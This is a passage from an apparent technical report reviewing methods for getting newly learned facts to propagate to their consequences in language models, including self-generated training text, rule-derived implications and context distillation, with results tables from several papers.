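| Question and answer | "What currency does Ines Okafor's country use? The yen." | The currency | The capital, unless another pair deals with it |
| Practice question with made-up details | "A book covers Japan on page 6 and China on page 72. On which page is Ines Okafor's country? Page 6." | Nothing that anyone would ask about her | The capital, the currency and the reversal |
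| Fact derived from a rule | "Ines Okafor speaks Japanese." | Her language | Anything that no rule reaches |

A correct answer to a question in the last column is evidence of something beyond prompt coverage. The practice question is useful here because it mentions neither Tokyo nor the yen.

### News items and self-written questions

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, compared plain fine-tuning with training on three kinds of text the model writes itself, an approach they call System-2 fine-tuning. Their dataset has 75 invented but plausible news items, 15 each in mathematics, coding, discoveries, leaderboards and events, and 375 four-option multiple-choice questions. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question about it asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Another item reports that Andres Patel has run 100 metres in 9.50 seconds,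 and the model must pick the fastest man over that distance.

The model that will receive the update writes the training text, with the news item in its prompt:

- **Paraphrases.** The model rewords the news ten times, under instructions to leave out nothing important.
- **Implications.** The model writes ten paragraphs about what the news implies.
- **Self-QA.** In one conversation the model writes ten questions that test knowledge of the news. In a second conversation it answers them with the news in its prompt, reasoning step by step and acting as if it already knew the news.

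The researchers then remove the news from the prompt and train on the rest. Every condition has 1,024 training conversations per news item. For plain fine-tuning, every conversation contains the news sentence word for word, and only the small talk around it varies.

Park and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The two smallest models (0.5 and 1.5 billion) did poorly even with the news in the prompt. Models with 3 billion or more did well with the news in the prompt but poorly after plain fine-tuning. Self-QA was consistently the best of the three kinds of text. It brought the larger models close to their prompted accuracy in mathematics and coding, but helped less in the other three domains. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model instead matched or beat prompting on discoveries and events. Paraphrases did little for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in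 a training run where implications and Self-QA both helped a lot, so varied wording alone doesn't explain the gains.

Some of Self-QA's lead may come from practice with the test's format. In the test, the model is instructed to write out its reasoning before choosing an option, and Self-QA is the only one of the three that trains on reasoned answers to questions. Reasoning first also makes chaining easier, as in Xu's battery experiment.

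The self-written questions also resemble the test questions. Park and colleagues compared the two sets with an embedding model, which represents similar texts as nearby vectors, and found them very similar, though not word-for-word copies. A model that has practised addiplication on 2 and 5 has certainly learned the formula, but it needs only to apply the same formula to 3 and 4 in the test.

They also reported the best of 11 checkpoints for each run, chosen by accuracy on the test questions, which inflates all the scores somewhat. The pattern was the same with the final checkpoint, except that accuracy after plain fine-tuning fell almost to zero. Guessing would give 25%, so those models had probably stopped producing answers in the required form after training on one sentence so many times.

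### Contextual shadowing

Park and colleagues tried giving the model the source of each answer by starting every training conversation with an exchange in which the assistant states the news. Learning almost disappeared for all three kinds of text and at every model size. They call this the contextual shadowing effect.

The fine-tuning loss explains it fairly well. A training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. Suppose the training text asks for the capital of Ines Okafor's country. The model might give "Tokyo" a probability of 1% without the news in its context and 99% with it, so this factor would fall from 0.99 to 0.01. Training then has almost nothing to correct, because the model already gets the answer right by reading the news. The assistant's statement of the news still counts towards the loss, so the training is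 close to plain fine-tuning.

Lampinen and colleagues saw a related effect within documents. When a training document contained several rewordings of a fact, splitting it into separate one-sentence examples consistently improved the results, but without added rewordings, splitting sometimes made them worse. They suggest that a model learns less from a sentence when the text before it already makes it likely. A model may therefore learn much less from one document that opens with the new fact and then lists twenty consequences than from twenty separate documents.

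Park and colleagues also found that as a model got better at answering from its weights, it sometimes got worse at answering when the same news was in its prompt, although longer training often restored that ability.

### Training the writer

System-2 fine-tuning uses fixed prompts, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the resulting text is any good for training. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues added such a check in SEAL, the system they describe in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. SEAL uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write text that it can learn from. The seed documents are passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and the prompt tells the model to list implications "derived directly or indirectly from the content". One round of training works like this:

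1. Take 50 passages, each with its set of questions.
2. Have the model write five different lists of implications for each passage.
3. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on each list, three times with different random seeds.
4. Test each copy on the passage's questions without showing it the passage, and average the accuracy over the three seeds. This is the list's reward.
5. For each passage, keep the list with the highest reward and discard the other four.
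6. Fine-tune the original model to write the 50 surviving lists when given their passages.

Step 6 chooses weights θ to maximise

Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ log p_θ(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is a passage and SEᵢⱼ is the j-th list written for it (SE stands for "self-edit"). The factor rᵢⱼ is 1 for the selected list and 0 for the others. As in deductive closure training, this is ordinary fine-tuning on the selected text. Zweiger and colleagues first tried more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithms but found them unstable. Even this simple version takes a lot of compute, because each round needs 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 separate fine-tuning runs, or about six hours on two H100 processors.

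After two rounds, they had the model write implications for 200 new passages, trained it on them, and asked 974 questions without the passages. They did this one passage at a time and then with all 200 together. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the table gives accuracy in percent:

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
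| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Adding implications from the untrained writer accounts for 6.2 points of the rise from 33.5% to 47.0%, and reinforcement learning accounts for the other 7.3. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1's text in the first column is within noise, because the standard error of a score near 47% on 974 questions is about 1.6 points even if the questions are independent. The lead in the second column is larger.

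Changing the prompt improved the score as much as reinforcement learning did under the original prompt. Asking the untrained writer for "a long list of implications" instead of a list gave a score of 49.3%. Asking it to rewrite the passage in a few different ways gave 49.4%, and two rounds of reinforcement learning raised this to 55.6%. So reinforcement learning also helped with a better prompt, but part of what it taught under the original prompt may have been to write more.

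The success of plain rewriting also shows that SQuAD is what this report calls a paraphrase test. The answers to its questions appear in the passage, so a model can do well by recalling stated content in new wording. It could score highly and still fail to infer an unstated consequence, such as the capital of Ines Okafor's country.

Before reinforcement learning, question–answer pairs scored 37.3%, the lowest of the prompts Zweiger and colleagues tested, although they were the best option in *New News*. The experiments differ in many ways, but the amount of text is a likely reason. A single set of questions about a passage covers only what those questions ask about, while several rewrites preserve most of its content. Park and colleagues had about a thousand training conversations for a single news item.

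SEAL learns a way of writing training text that carries over to passages it has never seen. It still has to write and train on new text for each passage, and its accuracy on earlier passages declines as it takes in later ones. The reward also requires passages that come with questions. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, the model writes its own templates for generating the text instead of filling in SEAL's fixed template.

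### Practice questions for each hop

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) based the training text for *CaKE* on an analysis of why unedited models fail two-hop questions. When Llama-3-8B answered correctly, they could decode the bridge entity at the last token of the prompt in 67.8% of cases, compared with 17.7% when the model had learned both facts but never combined them. In a third group of questions, the bridge entity was often present at the last token but apparently too weak to trigger the second hop. They therefore wanted training text that would make the model recall the new fact at different depths and then use it.

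The writer here is a different and larger model, GLM-4-plus, working from templates that the researchers wrote for each kind of relation. For a person who becomes a citizen of Japan, it produces three kinds of text:

- **Plain statements.** These say that the person is a citizen of Japan, in several wordings.
- **Late-recall questions.** Three people wear red, blue and green clothes, and the question asks for the citizenship of the person in green. The model must first work out who that is, so it has to recall the citizenship in later layers than usual.
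- **Two-step questions.** A book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the question asks which page shows the person's country. The model must recall Japan and then use it to find the page.

The two-step question avoids contextual shadowing because the prompt leaves out the person's citizenship. A model that doesn't know the citizenship can only guess between the two pages, which gives a loss of −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss approaches zero only if the model recalls Japan. The page numbers are arbitrary, so learning to answer "6" doesn't help the model answer "Tokyo".

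The second step is easier than in a real two-hop question, though, because "Japan" appears in the prompt and the model can look up the page number there. To answer "What is the capital of the country Ines Okafor is a citizen of?", the model must retrieve Tokyo from its weights, and the prompt doesn't mention Japan.

Yao and colleagues trained on this text with LoRA and tested the resulting model on MQuAKE. The table gives percent accuracy on a 3,000-case counterfactual subset, first for the individual facts in each chain and then for the whole multi-hop question. ROME edits a single MLP layer, and IFMET edits early and later ones.

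| Method | Llama-3-8B: single facts / multi-hop | Qwen2.5-7B: single facts / multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on the new facts | 66.0 / 27.6 | 35.1 / 24.9 |
| ROME | 86.8 / 17.6 | 75.4 / 10.7 |
| MEMIT | 76.3 / 11.5 | 82.6 / 11.1 |
| IFMET | 81.9 / 23.2 | 83.7 / 25.7 |
| CaKE | 90.6 / 57.3 | 90.6 / 61.4 |

ROME's scores on Llama illustrate the original problem, because the model gets most individual facts right but can rarely chain them. CaKE more than doubles the best competing multi-hop score on both models. It also helps with chains of three and four facts, although its practice questions have only two steps. With Llama-3-70B, its advantage over LoRA is smaller (65.4% against 53.2%), so larger models may need less of this help.

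These results are better evidence of propagation than SEAL's, because the test questions call for real capitals and languages while the practice questions involve pages and clothes. The comparison with LoRA doesn't isolate the effect of the practice questions, since CaKE's training text also includes extra paraphrases. The overall score also combines the bridge questions with the others. Yao and colleagues measured locality with general benchmarks, where Llama's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 63.0%. Such benchmarks would not test whether a model still answers that Ines Okafor comes from Porto.

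### Deriving consequences from rules

In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) used logical rules to generate implications, rather than letting a model list them freely. They searched Wikidata, a large public database of facts, for chains of relations that often connect the same two entities as a single relation does. For example, a person's nationality is often the country of the city where that person was born. The search produced 3,120 candidate rules. They had the language model rate how generally each rule holds, kept those it rated "true" or "usually true", and then selected further by hand.

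Their family example shows how a rule turns into an edit. At the start, Alice's mother is Rose. The inserted fact is that Alice's father is Carol.

1. The relation "father" matches a stored rule: a person's mother is the spouse of that person's father.
2. The rule calls for Carol's spouse, so the program gives the model the prompt "The spouse of Carol is".
3. The model answers "Mary".
4. The program forms a second fact, that Alice's mother is Mary.
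5. An existing method, such as MEMIT or LoRA, inserts both facts together.

Dong and colleagues tested this on the part of RippleEdits that deals with popular entities. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose from 18.6% to 58.7% on Logical Generalization, but only from 34.3% to 37.4% on the two-hop questions, which they combine into one score. One would expect this from wider prompt coverage, since explicitly inserting who the mother is fixes questions about her but does little for two-hop questions in general.

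With LoRA, Logical Generalization rose from 23.7% to 65.7%, and the two-hop score rose from 41.7% to 51.0%. Some of the derived facts may have answered two-hop questions directly, or LoRA may have spread the additional facts more usefully than MEMIT did, but it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

### What errors in the text do

The fine-tuning loss is computed the same way for false sentences as for true ones, so an invented implication, such as that Chauncey Billups was born in Finland, can damage locality even when the update appears to succeed.

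Rules can also produce false implications. Alice's father may have married Mary long after Alice was born, in which case Rose is still her mother. Many rules are only usually true, and one that infers language from citizenship would insert the claim that Ines Okafor speaks Japanese whether or not she does. Even with a sound rule, the result depends on whether the model knows the intermediate fact. If the model wrongly names Carol's spouse, the program inserts that person as Alice's mother. When Dong and colleagues restricted the test to questions whose intermediate facts the model knew, the Logical Generalization score for an improved version of MEMIT rose from 61.5% to 71.0%.

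Some rules also allow two incompatible updates. If Alice and Carol turn out to be siblings, they should have the same father, but the rule doesn't determine whether Alice's father or Carol's should change. Dong and colleagues' templates can record both options, which leaves the choice to someone who knows the circumstances.

Filtering helps to varying degrees. Having the model vet the mined rules raised Logical Generalization on a small Qwen model from 53.0% to 60.0% with the improved MEMIT, but only from 63.0% to 63.3% with LoRA. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) filters reasoning instead. The model writes a chain of reasoning for a question, and the researchers replace the final answer with the new one. They discard chains that are logically incompatible with the new answer, such as one that argues from Porto to Portugal but now ends in Japan. They train on the remaining chains, then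 use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. On MQuAKE, the model gave the new answer for 54.1% of the edited facts but correctly answered only 24.2% of the two-hop questions about their consequences.

SEAL's reward measures how useful a list of implications is, not whether the implications are true. SEAL keeps a list if the model trained on it answers the passage's questions best, so a false sentence about something no question covers doesn't lower the list's reward.

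However, errors in the generated text don't always prevent a model from learning from it. Park and colleagues trained each of their six models on Self-QA text from every other model, and a strong model trained on a weaker model's text could outperform the model that wrote it. Training still succeeded only when the learner was capable enough and the text was good enough, and strength in one did not smoothly make up for weakness in the other.

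### Explicit content or a habit that carries over

Training on written consequences could help by putting each consequence into the weights separately, or by teaching the model to draw consequences that are not in the training text. Lampinen and colleagues come closest to distinguishing these effects, because they controlled exactly which facts the model saw.

They used two sets of invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues. The training sentences always put the name before the description for set A, but used both orders for set B. If seeing both orders taught the model to reverse facts in general, it should have been able to reverse set A too. After plain fine-tuning, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored near zero on those reversals. It did worse than guessing because it always preferred names that had been prediction targets in training. With the whole training set in its prompt, the same model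 scored close to the maximum.

The researchers then used that ability to write more training text. They prompted a model to reword and reverse each sentence separately. They also gave a model the entire training set, picked out one document, and requested every consequence of combining it with the rest. Fine-tuning on the expanded text brought accuracy on set A's reversals close to the level reached with the data in the prompt. The sentence-level prompt includes worked examples of reversals, so the new text very likely stated many of the reversed facts outright. Without those statements, the examples of both orders in set B had not been enough.

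A second dataset, which tested more kinds of inference, described 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of real ones so that the model's earlier knowledge couldn't help. Fine-tuning on the expanded text improved accuracy on reversals and on syllogisms (if gruds are abmes, and abmes are rony, then gruds are rony). It often did better than putting the data in the prompt, and it even helped with simple rewordings of the training sentences.

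The hardest questions were about categories for which the training data gave only the parent category, so everything else had to be inferred. These questions stayed difficult after training on the expanded text, and putting the data in the prompt barely helped either. The two results are probably related, because the model that writes the expanded text also works from data in its prompt and is unlikely to write down an inference it can't make there.

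Lampinen and colleagues think the added text helps because it makes explicit the reversals and syllogisms that were already implicit in the data. This explanation fits most of the other results, including the success of rewriting on SQuAD and the narrow gains from rules with MEMIT. It fits CaKE less well, because CaKE's practice questions about pages and clothes improved answers about capitals and languages.

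Even CaKE's result doesn't show whether the practice made one particular fact, such as Ines Okafor's citizenship, easier to use in new questions or taught the model a general skill of using whatever facts it acquires. CaKE and ChainEdit generate new text for every inserted fact, so their scores don't show what the model would do with a fact inserted without such text. To find out, researchers could train a model on practice questions about some people, insert a fact about someone else with a single plain sentence, and ask about its consequences. The comparison of sets A and B is an experiment of this kind for reversals, and the skill did not transfer.

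## How does distilling in-context knowledge into the weights work?

Most of the methods so far turn a fact's consequences into text and then fine-tune a model to reproduce that text. Context distillation instead uses two copies of the model, one with the new fact in its prompt and one without. Training adjusts the second copy until it gives every possible next word the same probability as the first. Researchers had already used the technique to give models a persona or to make long task instructions unnecessary. Padmanabhan and colleagues applied it to new facts in 2023 and knew of no earlier work that had edited knowledge this way.

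### Teacher, student and transfer set

The seed document in their experiments is a one-sentence definition of an entity, usually the first sentence of its Wikipedia article. The update has four steps:

1. A generator model receives the definition and writes five continuations of up to 40 tokens each. These form the transfer set. If a continuation doesn't mention the entity, the researchers put the name in front of it.
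2. The teacher, a copy of the model made before training, reads the definition followed by a continuation. At every position it gives a probability to each possible next token.
3. The student, which is the model that will receive the update, reads the continuation alone and does the same.
4. Training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at every position after the entity's name.

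Write d for the definition and c for a continuation in which the name ends at token ℓ. The loss is

L(θ) = 1/(|c| − ℓ) · Σⱼ KL( p_T(· | d, c₁…cⱼ₋₁) ‖ p_θ(· | c₁…cⱼ₋₁) ), with j running from ℓ + 1 to |c|

Here p_T is the teacher's distribution and p_θ is the student's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another: KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), where v ranges over the vocabulary. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

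Suppose the definition is "Ines Okafor is a citizen of Japan" and one continuation is "Ines Okafor's national parliament meets in spring". Just before the last word, partway through training, the distributions might look like this (pretending that only three words are possible):

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.877 |
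| Lisbon | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.183 |
| spring | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = −0.110 |

The total is about 0.58 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. At a position where the definition makes no difference and both models agree, every logarithm is ln 1 = 0, so the position adds nothing to the total.

The derivative of this loss with respect to the student's raw score for a word is the student's probability minus the teacher's, or −0.5 for "Tokyo", +0.3 for "Lisbon" and +0.2 for "spring". A training step therefore raises the score for "Tokyo" and lowers the other two, even though the next word in the text is "spring". Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentence would raise the score for "spring" and lower the one for "Tokyo". In distillation, the transfer set provides the contexts in which the two models are compared, and the teacher provides the targets.

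The loss starts after the name because the student needs the name as a cue. If a continuation began "In Tokyo, Ines Okafor", the teacher would favour Japanese places after "In" because its context includes her citizenship, while the student's input would contain only "In". Training the student to match the teacher there would make it favour Japanese places at the start of sentences on any subject, and Padmanabhan and colleagues left such positions out to avoid these broad changes. As a result, the loss never trains the student to produce the name, so it doesn't directly help with a reversal such as "Which novelist from Porto became a citizen of Japan?", a limitation they don't discuss.

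### Results on definitions of new entities

On Entity Cloze by Date, the test built from Wikipedia sentences, distillation beat fine-tuning on all three models they tried. The table gives perplexity on the hidden words for two of them (lower is better):

| Method | GPT-Neo 1.3B | LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.0 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 28.5 | 9.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition and transfer set | 28.9 | 8.9 |
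| Distillation, model's own continuations | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Distillation, GPT-3.5's continuations | 25.3 | 7.8 |
| Definition in the prompt | 21.9 | 7.2 |

With GPT-3.5's continuations, distillation achieved 63% of prompting's improvement on GPT-Neo and 57% on LLaMA-2. Some of the remaining gap comes from the small transfer set. Using ten different continuations once each brought GPT-Neo to 23.5, compared with 25.3 when one continuation was repeated ten times.

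The third row compares the new loss with the old one on the same texts, but it probably understates what fine-tuning on those texts could do. That baseline keeps the definition in front of each continuation during fine-tuning, and Park and colleagues later found that this arrangement suppresses learning through contextual shadowing.

Results on Entity Inferences, the multiple-choice test, are less clear. GPT-Neo's accuracy started at 34.1%. Distillation raised it to 65.9% with continuations written by GPT-3.5 and 61.8% with GPT-Neo's own. Fine-tuning on the definition gave 57.7%, fine-tuning on the definition and transfer set gave 66.5%, and putting the definition in the prompt gave 60.0%. The test has only 170 questions, so each score has a standard error of nearly four points, which is too large to rank the better methods. The difference in locality is clearer. Accuracy on questions about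 other entities fell by 1.6 points after distillation and by 15.9 after fine-tuning on the definition.

The method could also insert up to 150 entities at once by shuffling their transfer sets together. It did better than MEMIT, which made perplexity worse with more than 25 entities. Larger batches somewhat hurt performance on unrelated text for GPT-Neo, but not for GPT2-XL.

Distillation did worse on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. On 150 of these, GPT2-XL scored 79.3% on the edited statements and 68.0% on paraphrases after distillation, against 100% and 92.0% after fine-tuning. Its score on neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same dropped from 53.7% to 22.8% after distillation and to 10.5% after fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that training on blatant falsehoods may damage other facts more than training on true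 statements about new entities. The success rate may be lower because the student learns to imitate its teacher, and a teacher given "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" in its context may still assign substantial probability to Paris.

### What the ablations show about the name

Padmanabhan and colleagues also varied the ingredients separately, using GPT-Neo. The changes are relative to the model before the update:

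| Definition the teacher reads | Transfer set | Perplexity on the entity | Perplexity on unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another entity's | Correct | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| Correct | Texts about other entities | −2.1 | +0.5 |
| Correct | The same, with the correct name in front | −4.3 | −0.4 |
| Correct | Correct | −5.7 | −0.5 |

In the first row, GPT-3.5 wrote the texts from the right definition, so they contained plenty of accurate information about the entity, but the student still ended up worse than before. This rules out familiarity with Wikipedia-like sentences as the main reason distillation works, and confirms that the content comes from the teacher's prompt.

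The second row is odder because the student improved on sentences about, say, ChatGPT after training on ten texts about ten other things. Probably, a teacher with the definition of a chatbot in its context gives slightly more probability to words like "chatbot" wherever they could fit, and the student picks up this tendency. The texts don't connect these words to ChatGPT, so the student has only become more likely to use them in general. This is also the only condition in which the student got worse on unrelated sentences.

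Adding the name to the same irrelevant texts doubled the improvement and removed the damage. The student had apparently learned to respond as if the definition were in its context, but only when the name appeared. It reached three quarters of the full gain without any text that was really about the entity.

That is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of the prompt coverage explanation, because a name followed by a sentence about something else does not closely paraphrase anything in the test. It also fits the account of recall by Geva and colleagues, since a change to the hidden state at the end of the name would be available no matter what sentence came next.

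However, the name could also act as a crude switch that makes words related to the definition more likely in the rest of the text. After Ines Okafor's name, the model would then give more probability to "Japan", "Japanese" and perhaps "Tokyo", whether the sentence was about her parliament or her birthplace. Perplexity would still improve, because the hidden words in Wikipedia sentences often relate to the definition. The unrelated sentences in the last column concern other entities, so they wouldn't reveal that the model had moved her birthplace from Porto to Tokyo. The ablations show that the model ties what it learned to the name, but they don't show whether it learned how the entity relates to the things in its definition or only a set of associated words.

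### What a whole distribution carries

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*, put fine-tuning and distillation into one framework. Fine-tuning also minimises a KL divergence, but its target is a one-hot distribution, which gives the next word in the text a probability of 1 and everything else 0. They then state what it would mean for a model to have absorbed a context c:

p_θ(x | c, q) = p_θ(x | q)

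In words, adding the context c to the query q no longer changes the answer x. If this held for every query, and the model could still use c as well as it did before training, the fact would have propagated to every consequence the model can work out when the fact is in its prompt.

Matching the teacher's whole distribution gives the student far more information per position. Fine-tuning on "Tokyo" gives it only the token that came next, while the teacher's distribution also includes how unlikely "Lisbon" now is. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, add that one-hot targets disturb predictions that were already right. If teacher and student both give "Tokyo" a probability of 0.7, distillation leaves that probability unchanged, but fine-tuning keeps pushing it towards 1, which may overwrite other knowledge for no benefit.

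The advantage of matching the teacher's whole distribution is mostly efficiency. If the researchers sampled many next words from the teacher at the same position and fine-tuned on all of them, 70% would be "Tokyo", 20% "Lisbon" and 10% "spring", and the average training step would be exactly the distillation step. Using the whole distribution gives that step in a single comparison.

Kujanpää and colleagues measured the benefit of this with a version they call prompt distillation, which uses ordinary documents and questions in place of definitions and continuations. The model writes questions about a passage and answers them with the passage in its prompt. The student is then given only the question and answer, and the loss is computed on the answer's tokens. They sample the answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. This garbles a few answers but does little harm,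 because the answers are only inputs and the teacher still supplies the targets. They also flatten the teacher's and student's distributions before comparing them, so that unlikely words count for more. Without the flattening, accuracy dropped by one to two points.

On 4,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, news stories, Reddit posts and product reviews, Llama-3-8B averaged 88.4% with prompt distillation, 80.7% with fine-tuning on answers to the same training questions, and 89.2% with retrieval, which looks up relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. Fine-tuning needed roughly ten times as many training questions to match distillation trained on a small set. A 70-billion-parameter teacher was no better on average than the 8-billion-parameter model teaching itself, which the paper attributes to differences in answering style. However, all the questions test recall of answers stated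 in the passages.

Their second experiment comes closer to testing propagation. HotpotQA questions require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, but the researchers generated each training question from a single paragraph, so none combined facts from two. Llama-3-8B scored 53.0% before training, 68.9% after fine-tuning, 73.7% after distillation, and 79.5% with retrieval. Distillation had a similar lead over fine-tuning with Qwen2.5-14B. The models can evidently combine facts they learned separately, and they do so somewhat better after distillation. But fine-tuning on the same questions produced most of the gain, so the questions and answers seem to have mattered more than the form of the training target.

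### The student matches only where it is trained

The argument from richer targets is limited because the student matches the teacher only on the transfer set. Each comparison covers the whole vocabulary, but the teacher gives "yen" a noticeable probability only at places where a currency could come next. If no text about Ines Okafor in the transfer set contains such a place, the loss can fall to zero while the student still answers "euro". The equation above holds for the training queries, but whether it holds for others depends on how the weights generalise, as it did for fine-tuning.

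Results for in-context editing (ICE), which Qi and colleagues built on that equation, support this. ICE adds a distillation term to the fine-tuning loss, using contexts written by GPT-4, and trains on the query that the edit is about. On Llama-2-7B, it beat the best fine-tuning baseline on locality by 3 to 5 points on three datasets and by 35 points on a fourth. On portability, their name for accuracy on rephrased and logically related questions, it led by only 1 to 2 points on the first three (for example, 61.0% against 59.3%), and the fourth has no such questions. The richer target on the same narrow query improved locality but did little for propagation. Distillation had also done poorly on MQuAKE in the comparison by Akyürek and colleagues.

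### Choosing questions that need the fact

If the transfer set is the bottleneck, one can change what goes into it. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, keep the distillation loss but train on questions in which the new fact is a step on the way to something else. Their procedure for a fact such as "Martin Luther King Jr. is a citizen of Vietnam" runs as follows:

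1. Another model, Gemini 3, writes a background story, a short fictional news report that explains how the fact came about.
2. The model that will receive the update proposes things it already knows about Vietnam and writes questions that combine them with the new fact, such as which currency the country of King's citizenship uses. A filter removes questions that don't depend on the new fact.
3. The teacher answers each question with the story in its prompt.
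4. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, without the story in 90% of cases.

They tested this on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1-70B, which are much larger than the models in the earlier work, and included two controls. One applies the same distillation to reworded direct questions about the edited fact ("Of which country is King a citizen?"). The other fine-tunes the model on answers to such questions. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3 and then Llama when the models answer without reasoning first. FictBio is their own dataset of 38 realistic updates, mostly new heads of government and company chiefs with invented names. MQuAKE-CF is a filtered part of MQuAKE with 341 counterfactual edits.

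| Training | FictBio, multi-hop | MQuAKE-CF, multi-hop | MQuAKE-CF, locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, direct questions | 86.5 / 84.8 | 23.7 / 24.9 | 52.7 / 14.8 |
| Distillation, direct questions | 88.7 / 92.9 | 36.0 / 52.6 | 61.2 / 68.7 |
| Distillation, multi-hop questions | 93.8 / 96.4 | 89.0 / 84.8 | 83.3 / 94.0 |

On MQuAKE-CF, switching from fine-tuning to distillation (which also introduces the story) adds 12 points for Qwen3 and 28 for Llama. Switching from direct to multi-hop questions adds another 53 points for Qwen3 and 32 for Llama. So the distillation loss helps with propagation, but for Qwen3 the choice of questions matters far more. Multi-hop questions also improve locality, perhaps because a model trained only on direct questions learns to give the new answer too readily.

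Fine-tuning scores well on FictBio but badly on MQuAKE-CF, probably because the two datasets often use the inserted fact at different steps. A typical FictBio question asks who leads the government of a historical figure's country, and the answer is the invented politician whose name the model has just learned to say. There are no other known facts about an invented person, so the questions can't easily continue past them, and the inserted fact comes last, where fine-tuning can do well. MQuAKE-CF contains many bridge questions, which use the inserted fact as an intermediate step, and fine-tuning would be expected to fail these.

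The large gain on MQuAKE-CF may come partly from overlap between the training and test questions. The training questions about King's new citizenship include ones on Vietnam's capital, currency and official language, which are also common second steps in MQuAKE. With about 30 training questions for each fact, the student may have practised something close to a good share of the test. Gao and colleagues rewrote the test questions as fill-in-the-blank, true-or-false and multiple-choice items, and accuracy hardly changed (82.7% for Llama, down from 84.8%). That rules out dependence on wording, but the rewritten questions still ask about the same consequences.

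Better evidence comes from 32 questions that require two or three new facts together. For one of them, the model must name the head of government of the city where Android's developer is headquartered, after one update moved Google to New York and another gave the city a new mayor. The researchers generated training questions for one new fact at a time, so these combinations should have been new to the student. Qwen3 got 71.9% right when it answered immediately, compared with 62.5% after distillation on direct questions and 36.5% after fine-tuning. When it could reason first, it got 99.0% right, compared with 84.4% and 37.5%. The gap between distillation and fine-tuning is too large to attribute to the small number of questions.

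Reasoning had the opposite effect on MQuAKE-CF. When the students had trained only on final answers, prompting them to reason step by step lowered Qwen3's accuracy from 89.0% to 43.6% and Llama's from 84.8% to 78.3%. In one case, Qwen3 retrieved the new fact, that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, but then described it as fictional and reverted to its earlier knowledge. The update had evidently added an answer without replacing that knowledge. Training on the teacher's full reasoning as well raised Qwen3's accuracy with reasoning to 83.0%.

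The stories also helped accuracy, which dropped across datasets and methods when the teacher's prompt contained only the bare statement. The drop was largest when the student learned from the teacher's reasoning. A news report gave the teacher a reason to accept the fact, but with only the statement, some of its reasoning went along with the fact without accepting it, with remarks such as "I have to go with it". A student trained on this reasoning learns the doubt along with the answer.

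### Splitting documents and keeping earlier skills

Writing a transfer set takes time, and a company with thousands of new documents might prefer to skip it. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, take the transfer set from the documents themselves. Their method, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), picks several sentences in a document. For each sentence sᵢ, the teacher reads everything before it, while the student reads the sentence alone:

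L = 1/|I| · Σᵢ KL( p_T(sᵢ | s₁…sᵢ₋₁) ‖ p_θ(sᵢ) )

The set I contains the chosen sentences, and the divergence compares the two models at each token of sᵢ. Each model can process all the chosen sentences in one pass through the document.

This drops the rule about starting after the name. Suppose a report says "Ines Okafor became a Japanese citizen on Monday. She will vote in Tokyo next spring." The student is given only the second sentence, which doesn't identify "she", and the loss pushes it toward predicting "Tokyo" after "She will vote in" for anyone. By the 2023 work's reasoning, this should cause broad damage.

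The measured damage was modest. The researchers trained four models on 5,000 invented news passages from a dataset called KUP and tested them on 500 multiple-choice questions. They also tracked seven general benchmarks. To compare methods fairly, they chose for each one the learning rate that gave the best score on the news while costing no more than about five points in instruction-following, mathematics or coding. Accuracy on the news questions, in percent, was:

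| Model | No update | Fine-tuning | Distillation as in 2023 | DiSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.5 | 36.3 | 32.1 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.4 | 38.5 | 41.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 32.6 | 28.3 | 37.4 |

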